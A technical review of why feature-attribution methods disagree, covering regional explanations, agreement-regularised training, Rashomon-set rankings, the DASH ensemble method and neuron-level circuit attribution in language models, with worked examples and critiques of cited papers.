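A prediction at 99% gets a weight of 0.96, one at 57% gets 0.02 and one at 50% gets 0. For models that predict a number, the weight shrinks as the prediction gets further from the true value.

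These weights have little to do with faithfulness, since a method can faithfully explain an uncertain or mistaken prediction. They also nearly exclude borderline cases, where a loan applicant would have most reason to ask for an explanation. The rescaling formula does not account for negative scores. Taken literally, it turns scores of −0.9, 0 and 0.5 into 0, 0.64 and 1, so the feature with the largest effect comes last.

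Banegas-Luna and colleagues tested WISCA on six artificial datasets with 10 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the outcome. They trained six kinds of model on each dataset and checked whether the consensus ranked the relevant features first. WISCA succeeded fully on four of the six datasets and did better than most other ways of combining scores. Like *TextFocus*, this test works only if the models use the relevant features.

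### Splitting a model into separate effects

Averaging leaves the cause of a disagreement in place. Functional decomposition can identify the cause, by writing a model as a sum of effects:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output over the baseline inputs, and fᵢ is what feature i adds when it alone takes its real value. The pair term fᵢⱼ is what features i and j jointly add beyond fᵢ + fⱼ, and terms for larger groups are defined the same way. For f = 2a + bc with a baseline of 0 and real values of 1, f₀ is 0, a adds 2, b and c each add 0 alone, and the pair b and c adds 1.

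*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms to compare three methods. Partial dependence scores a feature by its own term fᵢ and ignores interactions. Shapley values add an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in. The single-prediction version of permutation importance adds those interactions in full, as leave-one-out does. The scores for b are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1.

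Given the same baseline inputs, all three methods give the same scores for an additive model, which is one with no interactions, so any difference between their scores must come from interactions. This doesn't extend to methods that use slopes. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave very different scores for f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which has only one feature and so can't contain an interaction.

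A model with interactions can still be additive in parts of its input space. Suppose a, b and c are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 2a + b when c is 1 and 2a when c is 0. The table gives the attributions for the input a = b = c = 1, first with all inputs as the baseline and then with only those where c is 1.

| Feature | Partial dependence | Shapley value | Permutation importance | All three methods, within c = 1 |
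|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |

Splitting the inputs removes the disagreement. Within the region, the scores also correctly predict the effect of replacing any set of features with their baseline values, which no set of single-feature scores could do before the split. But c now gets a score of 0, because every input in the baseline has the same c. The description of the region therefore has to include the information about c, because a reader who saw only the scores could conclude that c doesn't matter, although changing it to 0 would lower the output by 1.

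### Finding the regions

Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree called an FD-Tree. The procedure measures how far the model is from additive on a sample of the data, for example by the squared gap between the model's output and the sum of its single-feature terms. It then tries splitting the sample in two at various values of the features that interact most, keeps the split that lowers the total gap the most, and repeats this within each part. A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight regions, and each gets its own explanation with its own baseline.

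Dividing the inputs into regions can reduce disagreement between attribution methods simply because each region is small. Inputs in a small region resemble each other, so their outputs lie closer to the region's average. This shrinks all the scores, and the differences between methods shrink with them. Laberge and colleagues found that even dividing the inputs at random reduced disagreement.

To separate the effect of removing interactions from the effect of shrinking the scores, they compared FD-Trees with random trees and ordinary regression trees. Regression trees group inputs with similar outputs, which makes the scores as small as possible. They fitted 540 FD-Trees to 60 models trained on six datasets. Regression trees produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either alternative, so removing interactions reduces disagreement more than shrinking the scores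 does.

One of their models predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Across the whole dataset, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among ten features, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this dataset first split the data into working days and other days. One tree with four regions then separated early morning from the rest of the day. The hour raised predicted rentals most at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

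Explaining each region separately can also reveal effects that a single explanation would miss. In a model of credit card default, a late payment in August raised the predicted risk for customers who had paid on time in September but lowered it for those who had paid late. An explanation that averaged over both groups would mix the two effects.

Some models need more regions than a reader can reasonably use. In a model of a robot arm with eight joints, each joint's effect depends on the others, and methods still disagreed in several of the eight regions. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that people have to understand both the regions and a separate explanation for each. They also warn that scores can jump at the border between two regions even when the model's output doesn't, because the baseline changes there.

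### Correlated features and the number of regions

Apart from interactions, methods also disagree when features are correlated and the methods use different masking, which is how they replace missing values. *GRANITE* extends the approach to this problem and covers three kinds of masking: a single baseline input, values drawn independently from the data, and values that are realistic given the features still present. It can look for regions where the choice of masking matters less, as well as regions with weaker interactions.

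The paper illustrates this with the model

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

where x₃ is either −1 or 1 and x₄ varies around x₃. Take partial dependence at x₄ = 2. With independent masking, x₄ scores 4. With realistic masking it scores about 4.96, because a high x₄ suggests that x₃ is 1, so x₄ gets credit for x₃'s effect too. Within the region where x₃ is 1, x₄ reveals nothing new about x₃, and both versions give a score of 2. The score is lower because it now compares x₄ with a regional average of 1 instead of an overall average of 0. Cutting by x₂ removes the paper's other disagreement, which comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

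The researchers measured how much disagreement remained on the bicycle data for three kinds of model. They learned the regions from one part of the data and tested them on another. Each range in the table covers the three models, and 100% is the disagreement without any regions.

| Source of disagreement | Type of explanation | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
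| Interactions | Single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions | Whole model | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking | Single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Masking | Whole model | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Dividing the inputs into four regions removed more than four-fifths of the disagreement in every case. Part of this drop must come from smaller scores, since the percentages don't correct for them. The bicycle data also suit the method, because the difference between working days and other days is abrupt.

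Smooth interactions are harder to remove. If b and c in f = 2a + bc could take any value from 0 to 1, some interaction would remain however many times the inputs were divided. Halving the range of c cuts the interaction's variance to a quarter, so the squared disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance would fall to 25% of its original value with two regions, 6% with four and 1.6% with eight.

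*GRANITE* can use fewer regions by keeping interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and removing only those among three or more. On the bicycle data, it then needed only one cut, between working days and other days, and showed the joint effect of hour and temperature for each. A reader gets two regions instead of many, but has to interpret a joint effect. The method handles interactions and masking separately, and *GRANITE* notes that removing both could take many cuts.

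### Training a model for agreement

The remaining approach changes the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), which rewards a neural network during training if two attribution methods agree on its predictions. Training minimises

(1 − λ) · prediction error − λ · [ μ · s + (1 − μ) · p ]

where s is the correlation between the two methods' rankings and p is the correlation between their scores. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement and less on accuracy. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, but its stated aim requires a minus.

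Both correlations are included because either alone can be misleading. For instance, two lists of nearly equal scores can have very different rankings. Training requires calculating how a small change in the network would alter the agreement, so a smooth approximation replaces the exact ranks.

They chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods. They describe Integrated Gradients as the average slope along the path from the baseline to the input, without the final multiplication by distance. If the slope at the input matches this average, the network probably behaves almost linearly between them.

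The experiments used small networks and three datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, for example from 56% to 79% between LIME and SmoothGrad.

The table gives the cost in accuracy, with μ at 0.75.

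| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

The researchers consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, whose explanations need no reconciling because its weights are easy to read. At λ = 0.5, PEAR lost almost none of the network's accuracy advantage over the linear model on bank marketing, about 15% of it on electricity and about half on California housing. In one California housing setting that rewarded only the correlation between scores, accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model.

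Agreement would be worthless if the network had learned to make both methods produce the same meaningless scores. To check for this, the researchers added one random feature for every real one and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in an explanation's top five. If the top five were chosen by chance, at least one would appear more than 98% of the time.

With PEAR, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data. On the California data, it rose for five of the six methods, including from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP. The paper concludes that training for agreement doesn't corrupt explanations, but the California results give this less support.

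The test is also hard to interpret because an ordinary network can pick up chance patterns in random features, and a faithful explanation should then give those features a score. The drop for SmoothGrad might mean that the explanations became more accurate, or that the new network relied less on those features.

PEAR made the networks more linear, which fits the finding by Laberge and colleagues that additive models produce agreement. But linearity doesn't seem to fully explain the increase in agreement. In the PEAR experiments, weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made other networks similarly close to linear, but agreement hardly improved.

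PEAR retrains the model, so it doesn't explain the one someone already has. If a lender has refused applicants with an ordinary network, retraining it with PEAR creates a different network, which might refuse other people or refuse the same people for other reasons. Explanations of the new network therefore can't explain the earlier refusals. Averages and regional explanations leave the original network unchanged, so they can at least be about that network.

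A lender that hasn't yet chosen a model can make agreement one of its criteria. On the California data, training with PEAR at λ = 0.5 would lower accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A linear model would be another 1.6 points less accurate, but the lender could read its effects directly from its weights.

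## Ranking features when equally good models disagree

When a lender retrains its model with a different random seed, the accuracy usually stays about the same, but the features can come out in a different order. The same can happen when it switches from decision trees to a neural network. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error on the data is no higher than a chosen tolerance ε:

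R(ε) = { f : average error of f ≤ ε }

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from an Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Such conflicts matter when an explanation is meant to describe the data, but not when it is meant to describe one particular model. A refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, so another model's ranking of the features is irrelevant to her. A doctor who trains a model to find out which measurements go with a disease wants to know about the data. If another model fits the data equally well but reverses the ranking, the doctor has little reason to believe either ranking.

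### Same prediction, different reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures how often models give the same prediction for different reasons. It compares five models trained on each dataset: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression. The first three use gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The comparison covers only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total.

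Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of model pairs with the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features by SHAP score, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Among pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression, 87.6% differed on at least one.

The 76.8% includes some trivial differences. If two features have nearly equal scores and swap third and fourth place, the two rankings count as different. Rank correlations, which take all the features into account, averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression, and 35.4% of all comparisons fell below 0.5. The models also weren't quite equally good, since the logistic regression averaged 79% accuracy and the others 82% to 83%.

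On census data about income, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top-three feature lists for 199 of 200 people for whom they made the same prediction. XGBoost's lists mostly contained marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's contained education, sex and age. An auditor using these lists to look for sex discrimination would therefore raise concerns only about the logistic regression.

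The study concludes that the kind of model causes these differences. One reason is that a logistic regression can't represent interactions, so its scores can't include them. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that used the same training data for every model. Two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost makes no random choices under the default settings the study used, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical, and their agreement shows little about retraining.

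Neural networks, which start from random weights, provide a better test. Two networks had an average correlation of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 between models of different kinds. Some of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the explanations, because the study used an exact version of SHAP for trees and a sampled version for logistic regression. Its check for noise covered only the exact version.

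### Reporting only what every good model supports

Laberge and colleagues propose a cautious way to explain a whole Rashomon set in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They report a claim only if it holds for every model in the set, and check the claims in this order:

1. Is the prediction above or below the baseline average? If good models disagree, there is no agreed difference to explain.
2. Is a feature's score positive or negative? If good models disagree, the explanation leaves the feature out.
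3. Which of two remaining features has the larger score, ignoring signs? If good models disagree, the explanation leaves the pair uncompared.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of features unranked relative to each other. Laberge and colleagues draw it as a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first feature's score is at least as high as the second's in every good model.

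The ranking includes only claims on which all the models agree, because majority votes can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three models rank three features as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three models put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. Unanimous claims can't form a cycle like this, because if every model puts a above b and b above c, every model also puts a above c.

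The drawback is that a single model can block a claim that 999 others support. Laberge and colleagues accept this because that model also meets their standard for a good model. If it fits worse than the others, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it. But there is no agreed way to choose the tolerance. They plot the share of possible claims that survives at each value and pick one by eye.

### An example with five networks

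Laberge and colleagues motivate the rule with an artificial dataset of 1,000 points and four features. The outcome is

y = −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃

plus a little noise. Features x₁ and x₂ play exactly the same role, with a correlation of 0.75, and x₄ does nothing. The researchers trained five neural networks, whose typical errors on new data ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. They then explained the prediction for an input where all four features equal π/2.

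In this case the correct scores are known. The product of cosines equals ½(cos 2x₁ + cos 2x₂), so the formula has no interactions and its SHAP values follow directly. The table compares these values with the results of two ways of combining the networks' explanations. In the last column, 3 is the highest rank and 0 the lowest.

| Feature | SHAP value for the true formula | Average SHAP value of the networks | Average rank |
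|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.54 | 3.90 | 2.2 |
| x₂ | 4.54 | 4.65 | 2.8 |
| x₃ | 2.36 | 2.23 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0 |

Both averages rank x₂ above x₁, although the two features should tie. Four networks ranked x₂ first and x₁ second, and one reversed them. With first place scored as 3 and second as 2, x₂ has an average rank of (4 × 3 + 2)/5 = 2.8. The network that reversed them had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no reason to discount its ranking.

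The partial order ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but doesn't rank them against each other. It omits x₄ because the networks disagreed about its sign. Everything in it is correct for the true formula. Averaging can't contradict any of its comparisons, because a comparison that holds in every network also holds in the average ranks and, when the signs agree, in the average scores.

### Checking every good model

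Five networks are only a small sample of the good ones. For some kinds of model, Laberge and colleagues can check the whole Rashomon set without listing its members. In a linear model with squared error, the good models' weights fill an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights. A formula gives the highest and lowest values of any score, or of the difference between any two scores, within that ellipsoid.

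Two features show how correlation affects the result. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ. If a good model's mean squared error may exceed the minimum by Δ, then the difference between the two weights can move from its best-fitting value by up to

√( 2Δ / (1 − ρ) )

Let the best-fitting weights be 0.5 and 0.3, and let Δ be 0.01. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference of 0.2 can change by at most 0.14, so the first weight is larger in every good model. If the correlation is 0.9, the difference can change by up to 0.45, so some good models reverse the order. Both weights are still positive in every good model.

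The researchers applied the method to three real datasets, the first of which contained 1,446 house sales. They first removed features strongly correlated with others, which makes agreement between models easier, and counted a model as good if its error was at most $200 above the minimum. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the low quality rating and small ground floor mattered most in every good model. The best-fitting model gave the missing garage a clearly negative score, but the sign differed among good models, so the explanation omitted the garage.

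For a house that sold for $466,000, every good model ranked the top quality rating first, but the models disagreed on the order of the next three features. Their predictions for this house ranged from $350,000 to $415,000, all at least $51,000 too low, so what they agree on is weak evidence about what made the house expensive.

The second dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It had given a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences a score of 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences a score of 3. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate these scores from seven features and explained the gap with Integrated Gradients, using the older man as the baseline. Age had the largest attribution in every model within 2% of the minimum loss. Race also had a positive attribution in the best-fitting model, but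 a negative one in some of the others.

This shows that race isn't needed to explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out that COMPAS uses race, because COMPAS is one particular model that uses 137 factors, and the researchers could not inspect it.

For the third dataset, the census data about income, the researchers trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest made from at least 798 of them. The lowest score a feature can get from any such forest is the average of its 798 lowest scores from single trees, which is quick to calculate. About 54% of all possible claims about the signs of scores and the order of features held in every forest. For one high earner, education ranked first and marriage second in every forest, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied between forests.

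For a woman with a low predicted income, every forest gave sex a score close to zero. This doesn't show that the forests ignored her gender, although Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a result in court to argue that none of its models relied on it. The data include a relationship feature with the values "husband" and "wife", so a model can use a person's sex without using the sex column. The forests are also very similar, since any two share at least 596 trees. The logistic regressions in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* often ranked sex among the top three features on the same census data, so agreement among forests doesn't extend to other kinds of model.

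### Why no ranking can suit every model

In May 2026, *The Attribution Impossibility* turned the problem into a theorem. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. The paper uses the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, but the proof works just as well for the absolute scores of a single prediction. A ranking can have three properties:

- It is faithful to a model f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
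- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set.
- It is total if, for any two features, it puts one above the other. (This is what the paper calls completeness.)

Suppose the set contains two models, f and g, that rank some pair of features in opposite orders:

φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(g) > φⱼ(g)

Then no ranking can be faithful to every model in the set, stable and total.

The proof assumes that such a ranking exists. Because it is total, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, then by stability it also does so for g. But faithfulness to g requires k above j, and a ranking can't put each feature above the other. If it puts k above j instead, the same argument with f gives a contradiction. ∎

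This theorem requires at least two models, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what scores can reveal about one model. This theorem also shows little more than that one ranking can't match two opposite rankings. It is harder to determine when good models with opposite rankings exist.

The paper's answer is an argument from symmetry. If swapping the income and debt columns would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged, then swapping those two inputs in any good model leaves its expected error unchanged. A model that relied more on income before the swap relies more on debt after it. Most kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees, allow such a swap.

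The argument doesn't require correlated features, since two independent features with equal effects can be swapped in the same way. Correlation makes the problem worse because it lets good models differ much more, as in the linear example above, but correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In data on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one measurement clearly mattered more. In data on loans from the company Lending Club, three pairs of correlated features kept a stable order for the same reason.

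There are three ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to rank the features separately for each model, which gives up stability. Another is to use a fixed order, such as always listing income before debt, but that order is unfaithful to some models. The third is to leave some pairs of features unranked, as the partial orders do.

### DASH

DASH, the remedy proposed in *The Attribution Impossibility*, also leaves some pairs unranked. It trains M models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance:

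average importance of j = (1/M) Σ φⱼ(fᵢ)

It then tests whether the gap between two features is large compared with how much it varies from model to model. If s is the standard deviation of the difference φⱼ − φₖ across the models, the test statistic is

Z = | average difference | / ( s / √M )

When Z is below 1.96, DASH reports a tie. Suppose income's importance minus debt's is 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in five models. The average difference is 0.06, s is 0.21 and Z is about 0.65, so the two features tie.

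DASH is less strict than requiring every model to agree. In the tumour data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had average importances of 0.940 and 0.901, but almost half of the individual models ranked the second higher. With enough models, the test would still detect the small gap between the averages and rank the first measurement higher. Laberge and colleagues would not rank the pair, because the models disagree. They also point out that models trained independently in the same way may cover only part of the Rashomon set.

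### How many models DASH needs

Averaging over M models divides the random variation in the difference by √M. If the true average gap is Δ and the standard deviation across models is σ, the averaged scores put the two features in the wrong order with probability

Φ( −Δ√M / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

| Gap Δ as a share of σ | Models needed |
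|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 31 |
| 0.15 | 121 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

When two features are exactly interchangeable, the gap is zero, and either one is equally likely to have the higher average, however many models there are. Only the test can produce a tie, and it would still wrongly report a difference in about 5% of such cases with many models and about 12% with five, if the differences follow a normal distribution.

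*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends at least 25 models because this brought the flip rate below 1% in a simulation. Another simulation in the same paper gave a flip rate of 3% to 4% with 25 models. In credit card default data, the bills from two months still had a flip rate of 16%.

The two tumour measurements needed even more models. Their flip rate was 30% with 25 models and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every selection of 50 different models would contain all of them. The paper reports a Δ/σ of about 0.15 for this pair, which implies a flip rate of about 14% with 50 models.

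### What the quantitative results assume

The theorem assumes only that two models with opposite rankings exist, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The full Lean project contains 305 theorems and relies on 16 axioms. Lean can verify that the results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe how real software behaves.

One result that depends on them concerns gradient boosting. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the paper predicts that the one the model picks first will look more important than the other by a factor of

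1 / (1 − ρ²)

This assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and that those counts follow a simple formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted factor is 5.26, but the split counts in simulated data gave factors of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. A corrected formula fits the shallowest trees better, and the paper treats all such figures as rough guides.

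The claim that DASH gives exact ties assumes that every feature in a correlated group comes first in the same number of models. Random seeds will rarely produce this balance. The paper also claims that no other unbiased way of combining the models gives more stable rankings, but its proof uses a variance bound for normally distributed scores. If a few models have extreme scores, the median can do better, as the paper notes.

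### How common unstable rankings are

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often the problem occurs. The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each dataset and looked at every pair of features whose correlation was above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one of these pairs, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%).

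The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of this increase comes from the standard itself, because a dataset with more features has more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to meet it. That pair could be two features that hardly matter. The survey didn't measure whether the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction says it does in 68% of the datasets.

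The paper also calls 68% a conservative figure, because 20 models can miss pairs whose true rate is slightly above 10%. But a pair with a true rate of only 5% also has a 7.5% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable. In a dataset with 30 such pairs that behaved independently, the chance of wrongly counting at least one would be about 90%. The survey supports the claim that unstable pairs are common, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the standard.

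In the tumour data, the choice of data split also contributed to instability. The main experiment gave each model a different split between training and test data, and 37% of all pairs were unstable. When the researchers fixed the split and changed only the seed, the figure fell to 23%.

### Explaining the model that made the decision

A lender explaining one decision doesn't need a ranking that stays the same after retraining. Its model is fixed, so a ranking can be both total and faithful to it. *The Attribution Impossibility* acknowledges that the theorem concerns the Rashomon set and that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Instability becomes a problem when someone retrains the model or compares it with others.

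The paper's lending example blurs this distinction. In a simulation with 25 models and 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. The paper recommends DASH for the notices lenders send, because its main reasons were the same every time. But US rules require accurate reasons, and only the deployed model scored the applicant.

Averaging feature scores over equally good models can misdescribe every one of them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two records of the same income and always match. Model A computes 2x₁ and model B computes 2x₂, so their outputs always agree. For an applicant whose income is 1 above average, SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2 and 0 under model A, and 0 and 2 under model B, which average to 1 and 1. If model A made the decision, a clerical error in x₂ alone would have had no effect, but the averaged explanation suggests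 that it would.

The average would be right if the lender used both models and averaged their predictions. The combined model would be x₁ + x₂, with SHAP values of 1 and 1, because averaging models also averages their SHAP values. DASH lacks this property because it averages absolute values. If a feature scores +1 in one model and −1 in the other, DASH gives it an importance of 1, but its SHAP value in the combined model is 0.

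In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average over models that differ even more. They explain a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each with a different attribution method, and rescale the three lists of scores to the same length before averaging them. If one model predicts the other class, they reverse the signs of its scores so that all three lists refer to the same class, but an explanation of a refusal would then include scores from a model that would have approved the loan. They mainly measure whether similar inputs get similar explanations, which doesn't test whether the average describes any of the three models.

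Audits raise the same question about which model an explanation should describe. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers an audit in which a person's postcode, which can stand in for race, is the third most important feature in one model and the eighth after retraining. It concludes that the audit's result depends on the random seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute. But if both sets of scores are correct, the two models rely on the postcode to different degrees, and an auditor who reports how much the deployed model relies on it is right. The auditor would be wrong only to assume that the next version will rely on it to the same degree.

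For most purposes, the most informative report would give the deployed model's own scores and mention which comparisons other good models reverse. For uses such as debugging, *The Attribution Impossibility* likewise suggests showing the single model's scores with a warning about instability. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* suggests basing such a warning on the average rank correlation between several models' explanations of the same prediction. When this correlation was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. A low correlation is a reason for a doctor not to draw conclusions about a disease from one model, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a reason to doubt an accurate explanation of the model that refused her.

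## Attribution to features inside language models

Scores for the words in a prompt can show which words a language model relied on, but not how it used them. Scores for features inside the model can reveal some of the steps between the prompt and the output. These scores are also easier to test directly, because a researcher can switch off a single neuron and let the rest of the model run as usual.

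The main difficulty is the number of features. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons, and each has an activation at every token (a word or part of a word), so a full list of scores for a five-token prompt would have more than two million entries. Researchers therefore keep only the highest-scoring features, which form a circuit, and check whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour.

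### From scores to a circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. In the earlier example of "The parents", the output to explain is the model's preference for "are" over "is",

m = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

An attribution method scores every neuron for its contribution to m. The circuit consists of either the k neurons with the highest scores or every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

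High individual scores don't guarantee that the neurons produce the behaviour together, so researchers test the circuit as a group by ablation. In this case, ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with its average over many prompts. Let m(M) be the preference in the full model M, m(C) the preference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, m(M∖C) the preference when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the preference when everything is ablated. With each m averaged over the test prompts,

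faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

completeness = ( m(M∖C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the full preference by itself, and a completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the preference. Confusingly, a low completeness score means that the circuit is complete. The two scores are rescaled versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are used to evaluate lists of input features.

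Suppose the full model has a preference of 4.5, which falls to 0.5 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.1, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves 1.7, its completeness is 1.2/4 = 0.3, so neurons outside the circuit can still produce 30% of the preference.

The two measures detect different mistakes. The table shows the circuit {a, b} in two small models. Both models output 3 when a, b and c are all 1, and 0 when all three are 0.

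| Model | Output with only a and b | Output without a and b | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + bc | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2a + max(b, c) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

In both cases, the circuit is missing c. Only faithfulness detects the omission when b and c are both needed, and only completeness detects it when c can replace b.

Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* describes older versions of both measures. Faithfulness was the plain difference m(M) − m(C), which was 0.46 out of 3.56 for one circuit, meaning that the circuit recovered 87% of the preference. The older completeness test removes a group K of circuit members from both the circuit and the full model, and compares what is left:

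m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)

It does this for every possible group K of neurons in the circuit. For the model 2a + max(b, c), removing b leaves the circuit with an output of 2 but the full model with an output of 3, which reveals that the circuit is missing c. A circuit of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰ such groups, too many to check. The newer measure in effect checks only the case where K is the whole circuit.

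Both newer measures compare averages over prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and undershoots by the same amount on the other half still has a faithfulness of 1. Miller and colleagues, cited in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also found that faithfulness measures are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how the ablation is done.

### Neurons and SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B

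Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of neurons would be much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in an ICML 2026 paper. They used four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". For each template, they calculated scores on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

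The neurons in each layer of Llama belong to a block called an MLP. The block computes the neurons' activations, then combines them into a shorter list of outputs, which it adds to a running total passed from layer to layer. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used these outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues tried both the activations and the outputs, as well as SAE features and other parts of the model.

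They plotted faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes in the circuit, where a node is one unit at one token. Adding nodes eventually brings any circuit to the ideal values, since a circuit containing every node is the whole model. Better units reach those values with fewer nodes. With Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to have separate roles, while each output mixes many neurons.

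SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits at this point. Replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP, which halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass through the model instead of ten. The earlier circuits had therefore been larger than necessary partly because their scores ranked neurons in the wrong order.

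The advantage of activations over outputs also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It appeared in Llama, too, when the researchers scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of a matching sentence. The Llama result matters in practice because most real prompts don't come with a matching sentence that differs in only one respect.

However, the circuit of 200 neurons explains only how the model chooses between two forms of a verb. It can leave out neurons that raise the scores of both forms equally, such as any that indicate a verb should come next. If the averages used for ablation come from sentences with the same template, they also preserve whatever those sentences have in common.

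The comparison also counts nodes without measuring how easy they are to understand. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with features from a network similar to an SAE, and found that the learned features were much better on every measure, including automated scores for interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were rather than by their attribution scores. That could explain why the neurons reproduced the model poorly, but not why they were harder to interpret.

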